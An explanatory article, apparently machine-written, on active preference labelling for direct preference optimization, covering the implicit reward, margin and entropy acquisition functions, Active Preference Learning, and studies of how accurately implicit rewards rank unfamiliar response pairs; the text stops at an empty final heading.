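# Active direct preference optimization: choosing which preference pairs to label by the model's own implicit reward

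## What is active preference labelling for DPO, and what is it meant to save?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and decides which is better, and training then shifts the model's probabilities towards the preferred one. Each judgement costs money, and most developers have far more prompts than judgements they can afford. In active preference labelling, the developer uses the partly trained model's own probabilities to choose which comparisons to have labelled next. This is meant to reduce the number of judgements needed, but it increases computing time, sometimes by a lot.

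### Preference pairs and their price

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, and an annotator marks which response is better. In *Lecture 8* of his course on training models from feedback, Nathan Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which two commercial models wrote for the same request in February 2025. One rhymes neatly, while the other is looser and plays on the goldfish's three-second memory. Preference training exists for cases like this, where neither response is correct or incorrect. People and models can also often pick the better of two answers when they could not have written it themselves.

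The annotator may be a person, a reward model (a network that gives each response a numerical score) or another language model. Human annotators usually see the responses side by side, sometimes with a graded scale between them. Lambert points out in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that some early projects offered eight grades but kept only the winner for training. When only the winner is kept, each label provides at most one bit of information.

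Collecting human judgements at scale is expensive. Lambert estimates that a serious effort costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions. He describes a small contract of about 500,000 dollars, delivered in weekly batches over about six weeks, and says the buyer should expect to discard much of the early material. Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) report in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* that OpenAI engaged 40 labellers and worked with over 100,000 labelled examples for InstructGPT, its 2022 project to align GPT-3. They expect the problem to be worst in fields such as health and science, where annotators have to be experts. The Substack author ddkang estimated in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that spending on data labelling in 2024 was about 3.1 times the marginal computing cost of training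 that year's leading models. That estimate is based on labelling firms' revenues and covers all kinds of labelling, so it shows the size of the industry rather than the price of a preference label.

Language models judge far more cheaply than people, and much academic work relies on them, but they have not solved the labelling problem. According to *RLTHF* (2025), an AI judge can be misled by the wording of its instructions, the difficulty of the task, its own biases and its limited ability. The examples it struggles with are often the ones a specialised model most needs. Privacy rules can also add to the cost of labelling, since a firm that fine-tunes a model for a customer may not have access to all of the customer's data. According to a chapter on synthetic data in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, academic studies find AI-made preference data about as good as human data, yet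 the leading laboratories still treat human data as a competitive advantage. AI judgements also cost money. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 both to label data and to evaluate their models, and the expense kept them from testing the models after every round.

### From comparisons to an implicit reward

Learning from comparisons requires some rule that connects them to quality. Nearly all the work on DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one response to another is the logistic function of the difference:

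$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards have an even chance of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response has about a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, it has about an 88% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change the predictions.

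The older way to use this model, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. The developer first trains a separate reward model to predict the annotators' verdicts. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

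Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, with trainable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen model that is usually the same network just before preference training. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and beta sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards text unlike the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. The procedure is cumbersome because the usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a reward model and a value model in memory, each of which may be about as large as the language model itself.

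Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. For any reward function, the policy that maximises the objective above has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In words: take the reference policy, multiply the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which makes it hopelessly expensive to compute. But take logarithms and solve for the reward, and the result is

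$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair share it, the Bradley-Terry model uses only their difference, and so it cancels. What is left, with the policy in training put in place of the ideal one, is the implicit reward:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

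The DPO loss is the negative log-probability that the Bradley-Terry model, fed with this reward, assigns to the verdicts, averaged over labelled pairs with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

This is an ordinary classification loss, which a developer can minimise by gradient descent without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, as long as the reference policy gives every response some probability, every reward function can be written as an implicit reward of this form, up to a constant for each prompt. In their 2023 tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's output to a human-written summary about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO.

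Beta determines how far the policy must move from the reference to fit the annotators' verdicts. Suppose training has doubled the probability of response A relative to the reference and halved that of response B. With beta at 1, the implicit rewards are log 2 and minus log 2, and the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is 80%. With beta at 0.2, the value Muldrew and colleagues chose, the same shift gives only 57%. A high beta therefore keeps the policy near the reference, while a low beta requires larger movements, which risk over-optimisation, as Lambert warns in *Lecture 6* of the same course. Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5.

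The implicit reward measures how much more likely the policy has become to produce a response than the reference model was, so even a rare response can score high. Before any preference training the two models are identical, and the implicit reward of every response is zero. It is also safer to read the reward as a comparison within a pair than as a score for a single response, because the loss depends only on the gap between winner and loser. Lambert notes that the winner's probability can fall during training, provided the loser's falls faster.

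The reason for choosing pairs with care lies in the gradient of the loss. Each labelled pair pushes the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down, with a weight of

$$\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)$$

The weight is 0.88 if the implicit reward currently puts the losing response ahead by 2, and 0.12 if it puts the winning response ahead by 2. At this margin, a label that contradicts the model's current ranking counts about seven times as much as one that confirms it, but both cost the same. Nobody knows whether a label will contradict or confirm the ranking until the annotator has answered.

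### One round of active learning

Active learning is an older idea in machine learning: use the current state of a model to decide which examples it should learn from next. In the pool-based version the developer has a closed pool of unlabelled examples and picks some of them for labelling. The score that ranks the candidates is the acquisition function. Muldrew and colleagues built such a loop around DPO and called it Active Preference Learning (APL); it ranks candidates by entropy, by the gap in implicit reward, or by both. On Reddit posts, with the gap alone, a round runs like this:

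1. Draw 2,048 posts at random from a training set of about 20,000.
2. Have the current model write two summaries of each.
3. Score every pair with the acquisition function.
4. Send the 128 highest-scoring pairs to the annotator, here GPT-4.
5. Add the verdicts to those from earlier rounds and train with DPO on the whole collection.
6. Start again from the first step, until the labelling budget runs out.

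With a budget of 512 judgements, the loop runs four times. The model writes 8,192 pairs of summaries in total, and the annotator sees one pair in sixteen. In a classic use of active learning, such as sorting photographs, there is no generation step because the photographs already exist. Here the pool holds only prompts, so the model has to write the summaries before anyone can score them.

Methods differ at several points in this loop, including whether they score prompts or finished pairs. Scoring prompts lets a developer discard some before generating comparison pairs for them, but the score cannot reflect the two responses the annotator would see.

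Another choice is between fresh responses and stored ones. Mehta and colleagues offer an online version, in which the model in training writes the responses, and an offline version, which picks from existing preference data. Lambert favours responses from the current model or a closely related one, since different models write in different patterns, though he concedes that the need for this is not well documented. Fresh responses also require an annotator to be available during training. This is easy to arrange with GPT-4 but harder with people, because labelling firms plan their workforces weeks ahead. Their contracts are poorly suited to repeatedly labelling 128 pairs and then waiting for a training run.

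In every round, Muldrew and colleagues go back to the original model and train it to convergence on all the labels collected so far. This is wasteful, but it means that differences between two runs come from the labels and not from the order in which the model was trained on them. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps updating the same policy from one batch to the next. Even so, a cycle of selecting, labelling and updating took about 20 times as long with APL as with random selection. Muldrew and colleagues state that their choice assumes labels cost more than the extra training. That is easy to believe if the annotator is a physician, but probably false if it is a small reward model running on the next graphics card.

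### Why random selection is the baseline

Any claim that an active method saves labels needs a baseline. The natural one is random selection, with pairs drawn uniformly from the same pool, the same number of labels and the same training. In the experiments of Muldrew and colleagues, this amounts to ordinary DPO. The active method is useful if it produces a better model from the same number of labels, or an equally good model from fewer.

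Random selection is a strong baseline, and Oh and colleagues found it hard to beat with newer models. It takes no computing time and reproduces the pool's mix of topics, so if the pool resembles what users will ask, the labelled pairs do too. An acquisition function is designed to skew that mix. When it scores each pair separately and takes the top 128, it may select many versions of the same awkward case, and the later ones teach the model little. Muldrew and colleagues left measures of diversity within a batch to future work.

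The words "from the same pool" matter in that definition. If the active method uses fresh responses while the baseline trains on an old stored dataset, an advantage may come from the fresher responses and be wrongly credited to the selection rule. The same error can occur if the baseline gets fewer training steps.

### Two reasons for an uncertain prediction

Most acquisition functions select pairs by some form of uncertainty, which has two sources that call for opposite decisions. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data, and more labels could remove it. For example, a host who doesn't know whether a new neighbour eats meat can find out with one question, and the answer helps with every later menu. Label noise is disagreement or inconsistency in the judgements, which labels on other pairs cannot remove. A friend may order tea one day and coffee the next on a whim, and knowing all her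 other tastes won't let her host reliably predict which she will choose.

Preference data are noisy, especially when the two responses are close in quality. Rafailov and colleagues had several people judge the same pairs of summaries. When a DPO summary was compared with one from PPO at its best setting, two people agreed 65% of the time, where chance would give 50%. When PPO's best was instead compared with a clearly worse summary, which people preferred in only 17% of comparisons, agreement rose to 87%. AI annotators can be inconsistent too. When Muldrew and colleagues showed 50 pairs twice to each of two models, GPT-4 made the same choice more than 90% of the time and GPT-3.5 only about 60%. Some disagreement reflects differences in people's values rather than error, and Lambert lists whether to treat it as noise or signal as an open question.

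A predicted preference of 50% is a serious problem for active learning because it can have two causes. The model may have had no relevant labels, or it may have had many and correctly learned that annotators are evenly split. In the first case, a new label is well worth buying. In the second, the developer pays for an essentially random label and then trains on it. Muldrew and colleagues did not try to model epistemic uncertainty separately and left it for later research.

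### Why use the policy's own reward

A developer could score candidates with a separate reward model, or with several, using their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Using the implicit reward avoids training another model. The reference policy must stay in memory, but DPO already requires that, and computing a response's implicit reward takes one pass through the policy being trained and one through the reference policy.

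Mehta and colleagues also argue on principle for selecting data by the uncertainty of the model that will make the decisions, rather than that of a proxy. A separate reward model may be uncertain about pairs on which the policy already behaves well. Labelling those pairs would improve the reward model without improving the policy. The implicit reward is computed from the same probabilities that will generate answers after deployment, so any flaw in it also affects the deployed model.

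The method's weakness is that its score can reflect only the labels collected so far. In the first round the policy and the reference are the same model, so every implicit reward is zero and the gap between rewards cannot rank the pairs. Muldrew and colleagues saw no discernible difference between their selection rules after the first 128 labels, and they also attributed this to the starting model having learned nothing yet about the annotator's preferences.

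## What does the implicit reward tell us about a model's uncertainty?

Training on the first labels moves the policy away from the reference, and most pairs in the pool then have a non-zero implicit margin, the absolute difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that margin corresponds to a predicted probability that the annotator will prefer the higher-scoring response, and acquisition functions use it as a sign of how sure the model is. How much a developer should trust the margin depends on what else affects it, such as response length, and on how often the implicit reward ranks unfamiliar pairs correctly.

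### Why margins compare across prompts and single rewards do not

The implicit reward leaves out a term that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues cancel this term within each pair, and comparisons between responses to the same prompt can never recover it. If an answer to one prompt has a reward of 0.6 and an answer to another has 0.1, those rewards therefore don't show which answer is better.

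The implicit reward of a single response can be misleading. If the reference policy gives the right answer to a factual question 95% of the time, training can raise that probability to at most 100%. The log-ratio cannot exceed about 0.05, so with beta at 0.2 the implicit reward cannot exceed about 0.01. A good answer that the reference policy gave only 1% of the time can reach a reward of 0.92. The second answer scores higher because it used to be rare, regardless of its quality. The margin between two responses has no such ceiling, because the other response's log-probability can keep falling.

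High implicit rewards are not evidence of successful training either. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that a policy is always the best policy for its own implicit reward. On each prompt, the average implicit reward of responses sampled from the policy equals beta times the policy's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference. Ranking prompts by this average would therefore select those on which the policy had changed most.

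Computing the implicit reward also requires the reference policy. When it is missing, *Reward Auditor* (2025) sets its probability to 1 for every response, which leaves only the policy's log-probability. The margin then depends heavily on how short and predictable each response is, and much less on what preference training has changed.

### Converting a margin into a probability

Suppose training has raised the log-probability of response A by 4 relative to the reference model and lowered that of response B by 1. A is now about 55 times as likely as before, and B is a little over a third as likely. With beta at 0.2, the implicit rewards are 0.8 and −0.2, so the margin is 1.0. The logistic function converts this to a 73% chance that the annotator prefers A. With beta at 0.1, the same log-ratios give a margin of 0.5 and a 62% chance.

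To recover the probability that DPO fitted, the margin must be computed with the beta used in training. The choice of beta doesn't affect a rule that takes the 128 largest or smallest margins, because beta multiplies them all equally, but it does affect a rule that selects every pair below a fixed threshold. Published formulas should be checked for whether they apply beta more than once. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) includes beta in the implicit reward and then multiplies the gap by beta again inside the logistic function. Read literally, this formula would turn the 73% above into 55%.

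To express how uncertain a prediction is, Qi and colleagues use its entropy:

$$H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

Entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when the predicted probability is 50% and the margin is zero. It falls to 0.96 bits at a probability of 62% and 0.84 bits at 73%, which corresponds to a margin of 1.0. Most of the uncertainty therefore remains even at that margin, if the model's probability is right.

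Margins also tend to grow during training. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, look for wrong labels among those the fitted model contradicts. They warn that a fixed cut-off on raw margins flags an ever larger share of comparisons as the policy sharpens. A fixed threshold for choosing pairs has the same weakness. If another round of training doubles every margin, the implied preference probability for a pair with a margin of 1 rises from 73% to 88%, though its rank among the pairs is unchanged.

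To fix this, they divide each margin by a robust measure of the spread of all margins, which also cancels beta. They set each margin's sign by the annotator's verdict. An unlabelled pool has no verdicts, so a developer could divide by the pool's median margin instead. That would keep a threshold stable between rounds, but the result would no longer be a Bradley-Terry probability.

### An arbitrary first selection

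Every margin starts at zero, so a program that takes the top 128 pairs in the first round selects them by tie-breaking or rounding error. In Muldrew and colleagues' loop, this first batch is a quarter of the 512 judgements.

Qi and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring pairs with a model that has already gone through preference training, together with its checkpoint from before that stage. They then train a different model on the selected pairs. The margins are informative from the start, but they describe the scoring model rather than the one being trained. Using an unrelated model as the reference could also give non-zero margins, but these would reflect only the differences between two models that hadn't been trained on preferences.

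### How length changes the margin

A language model assigns probability to a response one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The implicit reward is therefore a sum over tokens, as Qi and colleagues write it:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token in two responses by 0.02. A response of 100 tokens has a total log-ratio of 2.0, and one of 20 tokens has 0.4. With beta at 0.2, the margin is 0.32, which gives a predicted 58% chance that the annotator prefers the longer response, although both have the same log-ratio per token. If every token had instead lost 0.02, the same margin would favor the shorter response.

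Small fluctuations also add up, so even if gains and losses balance on average, their sum usually varies more over 100 tokens than over 20. Selecting pairs with large margins will therefore tend to favor long responses, and selecting those with small margins will tend to favor short ones. Either skew may have little to do with what annotators care about.

One correction is to divide each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) does this as part of a larger change to DPO. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the full method reached a length-controlled win rate of 21.62%, compared with 16.39% for ordinary DPO, on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions on which a judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. The method also uses graded preference strengths and a learned noise scale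 for each prompt, so we cannot attribute the whole gain to the length correction.

Dividing the implicit reward by length only after training gives a score that training did not calibrate, because standard DPO fits its probabilities to the undivided sum. Khorasani and colleagues avoid this mismatch by normalising during training too, with a separately chosen coefficient in place of beta. Qi and colleagues report that their selection method stayed effective without normalisation, so the correction may matter less on some datasets than we would expect from the arithmetic.

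### Ignorance or a tie

A margin near zero has the ambiguity of any 50% prediction: it may reflect missing labels or a real tie. Khorasani and colleagues' model of preference noise shows why yes-or-no verdicts leave so much undecided. They let the amount of noise vary between prompts:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{q(x)}\right)$$

The scale $q(x)$ is large for prompts on which judgements are erratic. A reward gap of 1 with a scale of 1 gives a 73% preference, and so does a gap of 3 with a scale of 3. We can estimate the ratio of gap to scale from verdicts alone, but not either value separately. We can therefore compare the implicit margins from ordinary DPO across prompts as predictions of the verdict, but not as differences in quality.

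Several comparisons on the same prompt can determine the scale if annotators also grade how strongly they prefer a response and each grade stands for a known difference in reward. Khorasani and colleagues prove exactly when this works, and a single comparison is never enough. Most prompts in their training data had only one response pair, so they trained a small network to estimate the scale from features of the prompt. They caution that its estimates may reflect annotator uncertainty, task difficulty or unclear instructions, but also errors in the policies used to fit it. Response length can also distort the scale. In one example, two prompts had responses of the same average length but got different scales because the lengths varied more for one prompt than for the other.

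A contradictory label is also hard to interpret. Luo and colleagues consider a comparison whose true margin is known and whose recorded label is equally likely to be faithful or reversed. Even the best possible guess from that one label is wrong with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

where $d$ is the true margin. That is 27% at a margin of 1 and 12% at a margin of 2. With close pairs, then, one surprising verdict barely separates an annotator's slip from a legitimate minority preference. Identifying every reversed label among $n$ comparisons requires margins of order $\log n$, or about 9 for 10,000 comparisons.

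A single trained model gives only one margin per pair, and a small margin can mean either that the model has not learned which response is better or that the two responses are about equally good. To distinguish these cases, a developer can measure how much the margin varies across several versions of the model, for instance by switching off random parts of the network (dropout), or can collect repeated judgements of the same pair.

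### How often the implicit reward is right

Researchers usually test a reward by its accuracy, which is the share of held-out pairs that it ranks as the annotator did. Guessing gives 50%. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) compares the implicit reward with explicit reward models, which are language models with an added layer that outputs a score. Lin, Seto and colleagues trained both kinds from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on each of three preference datasets. They tested each model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets, with three random seeds.

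On familiar data, the implicit and explicit rewards were about equally accurate, averaging 76.7% and 76.6% over the nine combinations of model and training set. On the other datasets, the averages fell to 63.5% and 66.3%, and the explicit reward was more accurate in more than 90% of the comparisons. The exceptions included Gemma-2B trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Its implicit reward was about a percentage point more accurate than the explicit one on two of the other datasets.

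For active selection, the drop in the implicit reward's accuracy on unfamiliar data, from 76.7% to 63.5%, matters more than the gap between the two kinds of reward that Lin and colleagues stress. The drop is over four times as large as the gap, and it leaves the implicit reward misranking more than one unfamiliar pair in three.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested changes of wording separately from changes of subject. They trained each of six models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, as both kinds of reward model, first on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, and then on RewardMATH, a set of mathematics problems. To test changes of wording after training on UltraFeedback, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the held-out responses or translate them into French and Spanish. The table gives the models' average accuracies.

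| Training data | Test data | Implicit reward | Explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 64.6% | 75.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Same pairs, reworded or translated | 60.2% | 66.5% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.2% | 97.1% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics in different wording | 51.5% | 98.8% |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 51.7% | 50.5% |

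After training on mathematics, new wording alone reduced the implicit reward's accuracy to near chance, while the explicit reward was almost unaffected. But when models trained on chat were tested on mathematics and code, the implicit reward was ten points better than the explicit one. Different departures from the training distribution therefore affect the implicit reward quite differently, and a developer cannot assume that margins get steadily worse as topics look less familiar.

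The two studies' results differ on familiar data. Razin and colleagues found a ten-point deficit on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, while Lin and colleagues found a deficit of less than three points with Gemma-2B on the same dataset. Lin and colleagues had tuned beta, the learning rate and the length of training for accuracy on UltraFeedback, which may explain part of the difference.

*RMGAP* (2026), a later benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences, reported an even lower score of 55.4% for the implicit reward of Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO. A widely available DPO model can therefore be only slightly better than guessing on these preferences. Three explicit reward models from the Skywork series scored between 64.7% and 70.0%, but they were not trained on the same data as the DPO model, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of using an implicit reward.

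### When new wording reverses the ranking

Razin and colleagues also ran a small controlled test in which they asked models whether they agreed with various statements, and trained them to favour four responses expressing agreement over four expressing disagreement. Both kinds of reward ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, explicit rewards still ranked every pair correctly, but implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly, far below chance.

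The explanation lies in how one training step changes the score of a response the model has not seen. If training changes only the final layer, an explicit reward for a new prompt and response $(\bar x, \bar y)$ changes in proportion to

$$\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l} \rangle$$

where $h$ is the network's internal representation of a prompt and response. Representations tend to capture meaning, so a paraphrase of the winner gains as well. For an implicit reward, the change also depends on whether the same tokens appear. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one. If training makes "Yes" more likely as the opening of an answer, it has to take probability from other openings, and "Certainly" may lose some of its share. A good paraphrase can thus lose reward because it competes with the response the annotator chose.

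A model that writes poor answers can still have useful margins. Razin and colleagues tested an older explanation, that the implicit reward is harder to learn because the same model must also generate good responses. They used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Models trained to tell such cycles from other routes were 99.3% accurate with the implicit reward and 98.0% accurate with the explicit one, but they could not generate a single correct cycle.

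### Whether larger margins are more reliable

An acquisition function relies on predictions with large margins being right more often than those with small margins, which accuracy over a whole test set doesn't show. *WildReward* (2026) found this pattern in an explicit reward model. When the researchers kept only the half of its predictions with the larger score differences, accuracy rose to 87%. They also used half the test data to fit a conversion from score differences to probabilities. On the other half, those probabilities were off by less than 3 percentage points on average.

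There is less evidence about the implicit margin. Razin and colleagues report average margins, but they divide them by the spread of rewards in each test set, which would hide any general shrinking of margins on unfamiliar data. Muldrew and colleagues found many confident errors among the large-margin pairs their method selected. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that DPO made Qwen3-4B's confidence in its answers less reliable than supervised training on the same data did. That result concerns confidence in a single answer, not the margin between two responses, so it is only a reason for caution.

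A developer can check the margins on every new batch by comparing the model's predictions with the annotator's verdicts before training on them. The batch should include some randomly drawn pairs, because pairs chosen for their margins do not represent the pool.

### What the errors mean for selection

An inaccurate margin does limited damage when it is only used to choose pairs. The annotator still decides which response is better, so a bad choice wastes a label but doesn't make it wrong. Active selection also presumes some inaccuracy, since there would be no reason to collect labels if the implicit reward ranked every pair correctly. Selection suffers when the margin no longer indicates where a label would help. For example, a rule that picks small margins will miss a paraphrase that the model ranks backwards with a large margin, while a rule that picks large margins may find it, along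 with many pairs whose margin is large because the responses are long or because the model is right.

Selection also affects what the model learns. Rafailov and colleagues' proof that an implicit reward can represent any reward function assumes a policy that can take any form. Real networks are less flexible and may not be able to fit every pair. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with one prompt, three responses and a single adjustable parameter. In that example, the reward that DPO learns depends on how often each pair appears in the data, and if one pair dominates, training reverses a preference and lowers the average reward. An acquisition function changes those frequencies by design, and any resulting distortion in the reward would then affect the choice of the next batch.

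Sampling responses from the current model reduces one source of error because the labels then cover wording the model produces. An old dataset may instead contain wording typical of other models. Lin and colleagues showed the effect of such a mismatch when they trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback and then used two versions of LLaMA3-8B to generate new responses to held-out prompts. The implicit reward ranked these responses less accurately than the explicit reward did.

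Fresh responses don't remove the problem. The policy's wording changes with each update, and new prompts may still raise unfamiliar subjects. Razin and colleagues attribute the low accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs to differences in wording, which occur even among responses from a familiar source. Sampling also favours responses that training has made more likely. If an early mistake has pushed a good response's probability close to zero, the model will almost never generate it, so it will rarely be available for labelling, whatever the acquisition function.

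An experiment by Lin and colleagues shows the limits of sampling fresh responses when no annotator corrects the reward's errors. In each round, Gemma-2B wrote eight responses to every prompt, a fixed reward model, either explicit or implicit, chose the best and worst, and DPO trained on that pair. After two rounds, the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval had risen from 10.09% to 13.86% with the explicit reward, but only to 11.13% with the implicit one, and almost all of the implicit reward's gain came in the first round. In active preference labelling, by contrast, an outside annotator judges the selected pairs and can overrule the implicit reward.

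## How does Active Preference Learning select by entropy and certainty?

Active Preference Learning (APL), which Muldrew and colleagues published in 2024, scores candidates in two ways. Predictive entropy scores a prompt by how much the model's responses to it vary. Certainty, their name for the implicit margin, scores a pair of responses. They tried each score alone and a hybrid in which entropy picks the prompts and certainty then picks the pairs. On two small models, certainty raised the win rate by 1 to 6 percentage points over random selection with the same number of labels.

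### Scoring prompts by predictive entropy

For any prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. Predictive entropy is the average negative logarithm of that probability over the responses the model would write:

$$H(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Entropy is near zero when one response takes almost all the probability and high when the probability is spread over many responses. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France. If the model answers "Paris" half the time, "Rome" 40% of the time and "London" 10%, its entropy is 0.94, using natural logarithms.

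Nobody can add up the probabilities of every possible summary of a Reddit post, so Muldrew and colleagues use a Monte Carlo estimate, which means an average over random samples. The model writes $N$ responses to the prompt, and the estimate is

$$\hat H(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{|y^n|} \log \pi_\theta(y^n_t \mid x, y^n_{<t})$$

The inner sum adds the log-probabilities of the tokens in one response, and the outer sum averages over responses. Active Preference Learning sets $N$ to 8, which gives a rough estimate. Kuhn and colleagues point out that improbable responses have very large negative log-probabilities and dominate the average, so the estimate from a small sample depends heavily on whether it includes one.

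Computing entropy requires neither the reference policy nor preference labels, so it can rank prompts in the first round, when every implicit margin is still zero. For the same reason, a high score doesn't necessarily mean that an annotator could teach the model anything. A request for party ideas has high entropy because many different answers would do, and it should still have high entropy after training. Muldrew and colleagues concede that entropy alone doesn't capture how well the model reflects the annotator's preferences. They include it because earlier work found it to be a good measure of uncertainty in language models, and because they expect the implicit reward to rank pairs wrongly more often on high-entropy prompts.

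### Length and wording also raise entropy

Every token adds its negative log-probability to the sum, so long responses tend to score higher than short ones. Suppose one prompt calls for 50-token summaries and the model's negative log-probability averages 0.8 per token, which gives an entropy estimate of 40. Another prompt calls for 10-token summaries and averages 1.5 per token, which gives an estimate of 15. The first prompt ranks far above the second, even though the model is less certain per token on the second.

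As with the margin, the usual remedy is to divide by the number of tokens, but APL uses the plain sum. Kuhn and colleagues interpret the division as an assumption that expected uncertainty does not depend on length, which they consider roughly right for some tasks and wrong for others. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) adds that the resulting "probabilities" no longer sum to one over all responses, so the corrected score is a heuristic and not strictly an entropy.

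Differences in wording also distort predictive entropy. In a variant of the example about France, the model answers "Paris" half the time, "It's Paris" 40% of the time and "London" 10%. The predictive entropy is again 0.94, even though the model gives the same answer nine times in ten. Grouping responses by meaning before computing the entropy, as Kuhn and colleagues do, lowers it to 0.33. A summary of a Reddit post can be phrased in many more ways than the name of a capital, so much of the entropy of these summaries may come from rewording.

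### Scoring pairs by certainty

For a prompt with two sampled responses, the certainty score is the implicit margin:

$$\big|\hat r_\theta(x,y_1) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big|$$

APL first labels the pairs with the largest margins, whereas most active learning methods start with the examples the model is least sure about. Muldrew and colleagues justify this choice by the DPO gradient, which gives a pair the most weight when its label contradicts a large margin. They argue that early in training the implicit reward is still wrong often enough for such contradictions to occur. Researchers still disagree about whether large margins are the right target.

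The name "certainty" has also caused confusion. *CoAct* (2026), a later method for choosing which preferences to label, includes a baseline that it credits to Muldrew and colleagues. That baseline labels the pairs with the lowest certainty, which is the opposite of the 2024 rule. Interpreting a comparison with APL therefore requires knowing which end of the ranking the experiment used.

### The two-stage hybrid

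The hybrid rule narrows the pool twice. With the settings for Reddit posts, one round goes as follows:

1. Draw 8,192 posts at random.
2. Have the current model write eight summaries of each post, and estimate the entropy.
3. Keep the 2,048 posts with the highest entropy, and write a pair of summaries for each.
4. Compute the implicit margins, and send the 128 pairs with the largest ones to the annotator.

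Labelling and training then proceed as in APL's basic loop. For film reviews, the corresponding numbers are 32,000 prompts, 4,000 pairs and 128 labels. The training set has only 24,895 prompts, so a draw of 32,000 must either repeat some prompts or stop at the full set.

Entropy comes first because it scores prompts, whereas certainty needs two finished responses to compare. This order is a poor way to save on generation, though. Generating eight summaries for each of 8,192 posts produces 65,536, and the pairs add another 4,096. Certainty alone requires only 4,096 summaries, two for each of 2,048 posts, or about a seventeenth of the total. Random selection requires 256, because it generates only the pairs that will be labeled. A developer could reuse two of the eight summaries as the pair, but that would save only the 4,096 summaries generated for the pairs.

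The case for the first stage therefore depends on the hypothesis that the implicit reward makes more mistakes on high-entropy prompts. If it does, large margins should be confident errors more often on those prompts than on others. Because the method selects by certainty last, it leaves even a very high-entropy prompt unlabelled if its two responses have similar implicit rewards.

### Four prompts through both stages

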